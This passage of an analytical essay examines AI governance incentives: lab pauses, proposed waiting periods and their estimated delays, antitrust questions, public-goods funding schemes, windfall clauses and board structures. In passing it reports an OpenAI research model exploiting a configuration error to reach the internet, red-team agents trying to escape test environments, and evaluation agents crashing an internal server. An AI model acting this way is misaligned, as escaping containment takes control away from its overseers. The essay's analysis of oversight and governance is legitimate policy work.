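| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | "A real competitive cost", no figure |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No figure beyond the time lost |
| By 30 November | Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | No figure |

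OpenAI's pause in September came after one of its own research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had reasons to stop and fix the fault whatever its rivals did, so the pause is weak evidence of its willingness to hold back for the common good. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of agents then tried to break out of OpenAI's test environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired.

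The restart also shows how late a rival may learn that a pause has ended. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI's statement about it came on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused in sympathy and relied on that statement would have waited 22 days longer than OpenAI, twice the length of the original pause. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

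Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's statement that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its newly listed shares were up about 8% that morning. Investors evidently weren't alarmed, although much besides the delay affects one morning's share price.

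Google apparently paused less. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google had no agreement to break, and a company that slows down alone risks the zero payoff that a careful company gets against a hasty one.

### What they have promised

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the companies signed together, each has some assurance about the others. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and these terms are more about how companies check their work than how fast they go. Such an accord might be enough in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to hold back if the others do, but in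 a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by rushing.

Two proposals for stronger rules appeared on 30 November. Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before starting to train it or use it internally, as well as before releasing it, and publish serious incidents.
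- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and officials could block training or release.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A new model with much greater capabilities could not help to build the next one for 60 to 90 days, or longer if the responsible agency decided so.
- Officials could block a model that reached a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

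Anthropic promised to try a waiting period of 14 days on its own. The longer one is only a proposal for a law.

OpenAI's plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, asks AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also defend competition in the plan, which they say gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a checker, d is zero in the formula above and no realistic δ is high enough.

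OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. This is a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published its own figures the week before, on a logarithmic scale and for a fixed sample of company code. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for recent models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wants companies to commit to a first limit, which they would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

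A number is easier to write into an agreement than a word like "dangerous", but this score has two weaknesses. Companies train on different data and split text into pieces differently, so their scores may not be comparable. The score may also miss gains that a model makes after pretraining, which would give a company near the limit a reason to shift its effort to that stage. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing scores also shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In the 2013 race model, letting teams see each other's capability can make a disaster more likely. Companies would avoid this problem by showing their scores only to an inspector, who would report only whether each company was under the limit.

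### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better AI models. Each new model is delayed by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous one, but the delays add up over several models. Suppose a company needs 100 days to build its next model with the old model's help, and would need 80 with the new one's. If it must wait 60 days before using the new model, it does 60% of the work at the old speed and the remaining 40% in 32 days. That takes 92 days in total, a delay of 12 days. If the new model would have cut the work to 50 days, the same wait would cause a delay of 30 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when each model speeds up research a lot, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

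The more detailed estimates come from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the model's latest version.

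| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company's smaller research projects continued during the postponement. His estimate is compatible with Amodei's description of the loss as "very substantial", because Amodei was counting time lost against competitors. But if both are right, the postponement set Anthropic back substantially against its competitors and did little to slow the technology. The 14-day wait would take less of the company's time per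 model and delay dangerous capabilities more, provided that Anthropic kept to it throughout.

These figures all depend on one forecasting model, and Lifland describes his as medians of wide distributions. They also assume the rule works as intended. His estimate for the longer wait applies the rule to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could divide one large advance into several updates that each fell below the threshold. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research, and a technique that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful. Embedded evaluators with access to records of internal use could catch clear abuses, but they would have to judge borderline cases.

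Even under these assumptions, four months is much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland would make the wait longer, but thinks a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research is more promising. A cap would be easier to check because inspectors can count computing power, whereas they would have to judge how capable a new model is.

### When agreed slowness is a cartel

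A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to produce less or charge more. Its members face the same temptation to cheat as AI companies that agree to be careful, and need the same remedies. Suppose two companies agree to delay a release, which raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3. Customers lose 6 because they wait longer and have less choice. If the delay also spares outsiders 10 in expected harm, society gains 8 overall. If it spares them only 1, society loses 1. The companies gain 4 between them in both cases, so their eagerness to sign doesn't show whether the agreement benefits society.

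Under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, as Holland & Knight explain. Existing legal protection for joint research covers such agreements only in part. The law is also designed to make cartels unstable, for example by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, but a safety agreement has to be stable to be useful. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with inviting its main rival to collude through remarks on a call with analysts.

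PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. His September essay says that some of the most useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The economic case for an exemption is that a company in a prisoner's dilemma won't slow down alone, and its lawyers may advise it not to discuss a joint slowdown with competitors.

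Current and former antitrust officials from both parties, whose views are collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, are unconvinced that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan said that existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that real safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the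 lead.

The officials are persuasive about sharing safety methods. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could properly exchange technical information about cyber threats, and a warning about how a model escaped its test environment is much the same. But that statement concerned threats and defences, and Mondaq's article notes that it doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to sell safe products, but that is much less clear when the harm falls on people who aren't their customers.

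The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow down is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Congress could avoid the question by requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 days, since the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement. The rule would also bind a company that refused to sign anything. An antitrust exemption matters mainly if Congress doesn't impose such a rule. It should cover only named safety measures, require officials to be present at the talks, and have an end date. The companies would still have to keep prices, customers and product plans out of them.

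### Too slow, or not nearly slow enough

Some critics think no version of pacing is adequate. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver needs to stop. He later wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. His argument supposes that six more generations of models would lead to dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would delay those capabilities by at most 84 days.

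Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. His main reason is that making superintelligence safe may take many years, far longer than America's lead. Others, such as the Future of Life Institute, want a ban on developing superintelligence. A ban could be easier to verify than a speed limit, since inspectors would look for prohibited training instead of judging how large an improvement was. But a company that broke a ban would gain more than one that broke a speed limit, because it would have no competitors.

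Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz asks whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, he would be describing a stag hunt, and an assurance contract between governments would in principle meet his concern. If he said no, assurance about rivals wouldn't be enough to change his mind.

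Opponents of pacing think even a short delay does harm. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker. He objects that Amodei proposes to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off, and that established companies would write the rules to keep others out. Delay also harms people waiting for cures. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

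If AI would eventually cure diseases that kill a million people a year, and a 60-day waiting rule delayed those cures by 126 days, about 345,000 more people would die. The delay would save as many lives on average if it also cut about 0.004 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people on Earth. That is a small change for anyone who takes such a catastrophe seriously. But a delay might not lower the chance at all if companies spent the time on other products or less careful rivals caught up.

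## Paying for uses of AI that benefit everyone

Fines and agreements can discourage harm, but they don't fund useful work that nobody will buy. Some valuable uses of AI are public goods, such as published safety research, shared defences against cyberattack, and the search for drugs against diseases that mostly affect the poor.

Suppose 100 hospitals could share a free AI tool that repairs flaws in the software they all use. If its budget is F thousand dollars, each hospital gains 2√F thousand, so extra money helps less as the budget grows. The best budget is $10 million, which gives each hospital a benefit of $200,000 for an equal share of $100,000. But there is a free-rider problem, because a hospital that refuses to pay its share loses only about $1,000 of benefit while the other 99 still pay for nearly everything. If each hospital considered only its own benefit, the tool would get $1,000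 in total, because any further dollar would return less than a dollar to the hospital that gave it.

At that point, one more dollar would be worth $100 to the hospitals together. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) shows that this holds generally. When everyone benefits equally, people stop donating at the point where another dollar would still bring each of them a dollar of benefit.

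### Who bears the risk of failure

A government or charity can fill the gap in several ways, four of which are described below. One is an advance market commitment, a promise to subsidise purchases of a product that doesn't yet exist or isn't yet available to the people who need it.

| Method | When the funder pays | Who bears the risk of failure | Who judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | The funder | The funder, who has only a proposal to go on |
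| Prize | When someone meets a stated target | The researchers | Judges applying a test written in advance |
| Advance market commitment | As people buy the product | The developer, who also loses if nobody wants it | Technical experts, then the buyers |
| Retroactive funding | After the work has proved useful | The developer, who must also guess what the judges will value | Voters or a panel looking back |

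Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 25% chance of success. A prize has to be at least $40 million to attract a team, so the funder expects to pay $10 million, the same as for a grant. But the prize has the advantage of using the team's private information. A team that knows its real chance is 10% would accept the grant but wouldn't compete for the prize, because its expected winnings would be only $4 million.

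But a university laboratory without $10 million to spend can't compete for the prize. Rivals also make the prize less attractive. If two teams each have a 25% chance of success and would split the money if both succeeded, each can expect to win an average of $8.75 million, which is less than the $10 million it would spend. The prize would have to rise to about $46 million to keep both in the contest.

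Retroactive funding suits work whose value nobody could have specified in advance, but it needs trustworthy judges. Optimism, a blockchain network, has a programme in which voters reward projects that have already helped it. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines voting rules for the programme, including one that counts the square root of the tokens a voter puts on a project. Voters can gain by colluding under this rule. If two voters each put 100 tokens on a different project, each project gets 10 votes, but if they agree to split their tokens equally between the two, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes.

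### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Vaccine makers had little reason to serve these countries. Their customers were poor, and once a company had built a factory, it could expect buyers to push the price down towards the cost of making each dose, leaving it unable to recover its investment. A promise made before the company invests reduces that risk.

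In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidize vaccines (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million needed, secured the same share of the fund, $225 million, as a subsidy on its first sales. GSK and Pfizer each made that promise in 2010.

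By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, and annual deliveries were enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and his co-authors report that more than 150 million children were immunised in total and an estimated 700,000 lives were saved. At the original prices, saving a year of healthy life cost only $83.

Those figures don't show how much of the vaccine's effect was due to the commitment. A vaccine for rich countries already existed, and versions for developing countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped to design the scheme, acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual". Their closest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international organisation, GAVI, bought over a similar period without such a commitment. In poorer countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost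 five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have had the pneumococcal vaccine.

This is reasonable evidence that the commitment sped up supply, but two vaccines can differ in many other ways. An outside review, *Unjournal Evals*, recommended further checks on the estimates. The scheme offers much weaker evidence that such a promise can lead to an invention. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, but its developers had also received substantial direct funding.

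Activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that a price too low to attract any company would do far more harm than one somewhat too high. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

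### Which uses of AI have a target that clear

The vaccine's buyers could specify which strains it had to cover, count the doses and estimate how many children needed them. A program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis could be bought in much the same way. A health agency could test it on scans with known diagnoses and pay for each patient screened. Copies of software cost almost nothing, so the money would go towards development and upkeep instead of factories. The agency would have to repeat the test, though, because a program can become less accurate with new scanners or different patients.

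Predicting how the body absorbs a drug also has a clear test, since researchers can measure the answers and keep them hidden until everyone has submitted. OpenADMET, a project with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, will run contests of this kind. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) cites AlphaFold2 as a precedent, an AI system that transformed protein structure prediction using public data and proved itself in an open competition. A good prediction is still several steps from curing a patient, so a prize suits this target better than a promise to buy.

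Payments for shared cyberdefence are harder to design. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that ended in August 2025, with a first prize of $4 million. The organisers planted flaws in widely used software, so they knew what the systems should find. The finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 real ones. But a standing offer to pay for every repaired flaw would reward trivial repairs, or people who planted flaws in order to fix them.

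For much safety research, nobody can write a test that reliably shows whether a buyer should pay. A buyer might offer $1 billion for a method that stops models from deceiving their developers, but a model could pass any fixed test and deceive people elsewhere. As a partial remedy for distant targets, Kremer and colleagues suggest making users pay part of the price, because they won't pay for a product that meets the specification but not their needs. Similarly, a safety fund could pay for a method only after several competing developers had adopted it at their own expense. Until someone tries that, grants are the more practical choice. Commitments for AI would also tend to favour easy targets, because companies with a nearly finished product have the most reason to lobby for a commitment.

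### Quadratic funding

A sponsor may not know which public goods people want. Under quadratic funding, anyone can propose a project and contribute to it, and a matching pool tops up the contributions according to a formula. If person i gives cᵢ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

| Contributions | Project receives |
|---|---|
| 100 people give 1 each | (100 × 1)² = 10,000 |
| One person gives 100 | (√100)² = 100 |
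| One person gives 100 under 100 names | (100 × 1)² = 10,000 |

The method in the first row solves the hospitals' problem. If each hospital gives $1,000, the tool gets its best budget, $10 million. At that point, one more dollar from any hospital adds about $100 to the budget, which makes up for the hospital getting only a hundredth of the benefit.

In general, a contributor stops giving when the last dollar of the project's budget is worth √cᵢ divided by the sum of all the square roots. These fractions add up to 1, so the last dollar is worth exactly one dollar to everyone together, as efficiency requires. The proof by Buterin and colleagues depends on several conditions:

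- Each contributor is a real, separate person who acts alone and pursues their own interest.
- Contributors know enough about each other's giving to choose their own best amount.
- Projects don't affect each other's value, and each extra dollar helps a project less than the one before.
- Society cares about the total benefit in dollars, having dealt with inequality in some other way.
- Contributors ignore the cost of the matching money.

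The last condition matters because the pool pays $9.9 million of the hospitals' $10 million budget. If an equal tax on the hospitals funded the pool, and they took that tax into account when deciding how much to contribute, they would give less and the budget would be about $2.5 million. An outside sponsor avoids this problem but has limited money. Buterin and his co-authors therefore let the sponsor pay a fixed share of the match. With a share of one tenth, the original $100,000 in contributions would produce a budget of $1.09 million.

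The third row of the table shows the greatest weakness. Someone who owns a project and spreads 100 across n names receives 100 × n, so each extra name earns another 100. An identity check works only if a false name costs more than 100 to create. Paying only a tenth of the match lowers that threshold to 10. Audits can also help, but if they catch one fraud in ten, the penalty must exceed 99,000 to deter a gain of 9,900 under Becker's condition.

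Real people can also collude. If two project owners each split 100 equally between their two projects, each project receives (2 × √50)² = 200, and each owner gains 100. The deal is a prisoner's dilemma, because an owner who secretly puts the whole 100 into their own project gains 191 while the other loses 50. This temptation to cheat protects the public, so keeping contributions secret helps. Large rings withstand cheating better. The formula in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) implies that a member of a ring of 100 still profits if only a little over 10% of the ring keeps the agreement, as long as the matching money is unlimited. A small matching pool weakens the incentive to collude because it runs out.

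Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019 and paid out tens of millions of dollars. It asks contributors for evidence that they are real people, such as established accounts elsewhere, and has reduced the matching funds for groups of people who all give to the same projects. In *Aligned Economic Systems*, Gitcoin's co-founder Owocki (2026) calls each funding round a test of whether the method directs money according to a community's values, and acknowledges that the experiments are small. The rounds show that people will use the system and that preventing fraud takes constant work. Nobody can observe what each project was worth to everyone, so the rounds can't show whether the best projects got the right amounts.

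### What funders paid for in 2025 and 2026

Most recent money for safety research has come as grants. In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made awards to 60 projects in eight countries. That is about £450,000 per project. By comparison, the largest philanthropic funder in the field spent around $12 million on such research in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

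OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the fund chose, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The arrangement resembles the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat, because the companies pay but someone else chooses who receives the money. Although it is too early to judge the research, the fund's continuity already looks doubtful. The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later wrote on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

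Philanthropy helped to pay for the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research, which took part, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). No company could have sold that investigation to the public. But as the article's title suggests, the next wave of donations depends on AI companies' stock market listings, so money for scrutinising the industry may run out if its shares fall.

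The largest potential funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to a tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Giving has since grown quickly. In eight months the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, as TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports. The $1 billion is 0.6% of its holdings, and *USD1 billion is not enough* argues that the Foundation should give far more. A new funder needs time to find good projects, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. But the Foundation has also pledged $25 billion without a time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes, which makes it hard to show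 that the pledge has been broken or to enforce it.

Some of its grants address the free-rider problem. A programme of more than $125 million pays for open health data, including an attempt to acquire and publish the records of failed drugs. Mahajan and Trefethen explain that such data may never appear because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for it. For example, a company that has abandoned a drug gains little by publishing records that help others avoid its mistakes.

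OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to cyberdefence for essential services, beginning in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The help includes AI tools, training and technical aid, so it may cost OpenAI less than $1 billion. The number of flaws repaired would be a better measure than the dollars pledged.

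### Promising to share a windfall

AI companies could also commit early to donating a large part of any profits so extreme that only an economic transformation could produce them, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes. A company's obligation would rise with its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share the company donates |
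|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in a year when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, for a total of about $488 billion. They estimate that signing would have an expected present cost of only about $650 million if the company had a 1% chance of such profits four decades later. They argue that American corporate law would allow the promise given this low expected cost, because courts judge a decision by what managers knew when they made it.

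Because signing costs little, the promise is also weak evidence of good intentions. A company would be most tempted to break it after the windfall, when doing so would be worth $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. For example, a company could book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed. The promise would be more credible if it bound subsidiaries and successors and named a recipient with the right to sue. Taxation would be harder to escape and more democratic, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be preferable overall. They argue for the clause because it needs the consent of individual companies, not of a political majority, and can send money across borders.

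OpenAI has already changed a promise of this kind. Its original structure capped investors' returns and gave the nonprofit the right to all profits above the caps, as Not For Private Gain's *November update* sets out. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced that right with a stake of about 26% and rights to some further shares. Suppose the caps had totaled $300 billion. If OpenAI distributed $350 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the caps and would get $91 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI distributed $1 trillion, the figures would be $700 billion and $260 billion. In this example, the new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI has an ordinary success, but much worse if it has a windfall.

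Mowshowitz makes the critics' case in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, arguing that the nonprofit gave up most of its interest in the company's profits. The stake's one advantage is that the Foundation can start spending it before any windfall arrives. But the caps were meant for the case in which AI made a few investors extraordinarily rich, and OpenAI removed them as that outcome was becoming more plausible. A future windfall clause would need to prevent changes without the consent of someone who would lose if it were weakened and who has no stake in the company's other plans.

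## Incentives inside an AI company: owners, managers and staff

Fines, agreements to slow down and promises to share a windfall apply to the company, but individual people decide whether to test or release a model. In an AI company, investors choose directors, directors appoint a chief executive, the chief executive sets targets for managers, and managers direct the researchers and product teams. At each step, one party relies on another whose work it can't fully check. Each party also has its own payoffs, so a penalty large enough to deter the company may not deter the person who decides.

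### Where a penalty stops

Suppose skipping a week of safety tests would earn a company $5 million by bringing a release forward, but raise the chance of a $1 billion penalty by two percentage points. The company is worth $1.1 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its November share offering price. The chief executive owns $20 billion of its shares, roughly what Dario Amodei's holding, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, was worth at that price. The product manager owns $2 million of shares and gets a $10,000 bonus for releasing on time.

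| Who | Expected loss from skipping the tests | Gain from skipping them |
|---|---|---|
| Company | $20 million | $5 million |
| Chief executive | About $360,000 | About $90,000 |
| Product manager | $36 | $10,009 |

The company and its chief executive would both want the tests, but the manager does better by skipping them. Even a $100 billion penalty would raise her expected loss to only about $3,600. Making her repay the bonus after a penalty wouldn't help much either, because a 2% chance of losing $10,000 costs her $200 on average. So the company has to check whether she ran the tests and whether they were any good.

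The events before the attack on Hugging Face show how far down a company such decisions can be made. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. A fine on OpenAI would have been a remote concern for the people who made these decisions, though none of this shows that pay influenced anyone's judgement.

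### Why paying for speed can cost safety

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. The argument of their multitask model, applied to a release, has four steps:

1. A team leader divides her effort between speed and safety testing, and more work on one makes the other more tiring.
2. The company can count the days by which a release comes early, but can't tell how good the testing was, so it can pay only for speed.
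3. A higher bonus makes speed more rewarding and leaves the reward for testing unchanged, so she moves effort from testing to speed.
4. The company therefore has to subtract the value of the lost testing when it sets the bonus. If testing is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero.

For a worked example, let a be the days she spends speeding up the release, each of which brings it forward by a day, and let t be the days she spends on testing. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. She cares about doing both jobs well, so a day of either is worth 6 to her without any bonus. The company pays a bonus of b for each day gained. Her payoff, after subtracting the strain of the work, is

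(6 + b)a + 6t − ½a² − ½t² − ½at.

The last term makes each task harder the more she does of the other. She adds days to each task until one more isn't worth the strain, which means 6 + b = a + ½t for speed and 6 = t + ½a for testing. Solving these gives

a = 4 + 4b/3 and t = 4 − 2b/3.

Each extra day gained means half a day less testing. The last two columns of the table show the total benefit if a day gained is worth 10 and a day of testing prevents expected harm of 15 or 30. These totals include the leader's satisfaction and strain, but not the bonus, which only moves money from the company to her.

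| Bonus per day gained | Days gained | Days of testing | Total benefit if a day of testing prevents 15 | Total benefit if it prevents 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 124 | 184 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 128 | 158 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

If q is the harm that a day of testing prevents, the best bonus is 10 − q/2, which is 2.5 when q is 15. When q is 30, the formula gives −5, so a company that can't charge her for finishing early should pay no bonus. If the two tasks didn't compete for her effort, the best bonus would be 10, the full value of a day.

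The formula also shows that making the company liable for harm can change the team leader's behaviour, even though she pays none of the penalty, provided that the company adjusts her pay. Suppose a day of testing prevents harm of 30, but the company would bear only 10 of it. The company would then set a bonus of 10 − 5 = 5, and she would test for less than a day. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would drop the bonus and she would test for four days.

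Weak rewards work only with staff who care about testing. If the company replaced the leader with somebody who valued a day of testing at 3 instead of 6, testing would fall from four days to none, even without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to separate the jobs, so that the person responsible for testing earns no bonus for speed. That person also needs some power over the release date. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

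### Legal forms meant to bind the owners

A chief executive who answers only to investors may have reason to keep the speed bonus. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

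This lets directors give up profit but puts little pressure on them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance directors strike, and courts generally accept decisions by informed directors who have no personal stake in them. A hospital harmed by Anthropic's model couldn't sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit is costly.

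Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to act through the directors it chooses. According to the LessWrong user loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had filled three of its four board seats by October 2026, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. There is no known case of the trust removing a director, or of its directors stopping a release.

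The trust's board majority is also less secure than it looks. HeadTopics, which appears to be rewriting another outlet's story, reports that the trust elects three directors outright and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them, and the founders will probably control that committee. If the other six directors split evenly, the seventh would have the deciding vote, and the trust couldn't replace them by itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest.

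The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing the trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He had seen no explicit requirement that management let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

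The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers on paper. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives it the sole right to appoint the commercial company's directors, and the right to remove them, for as long as it keeps its special shares. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

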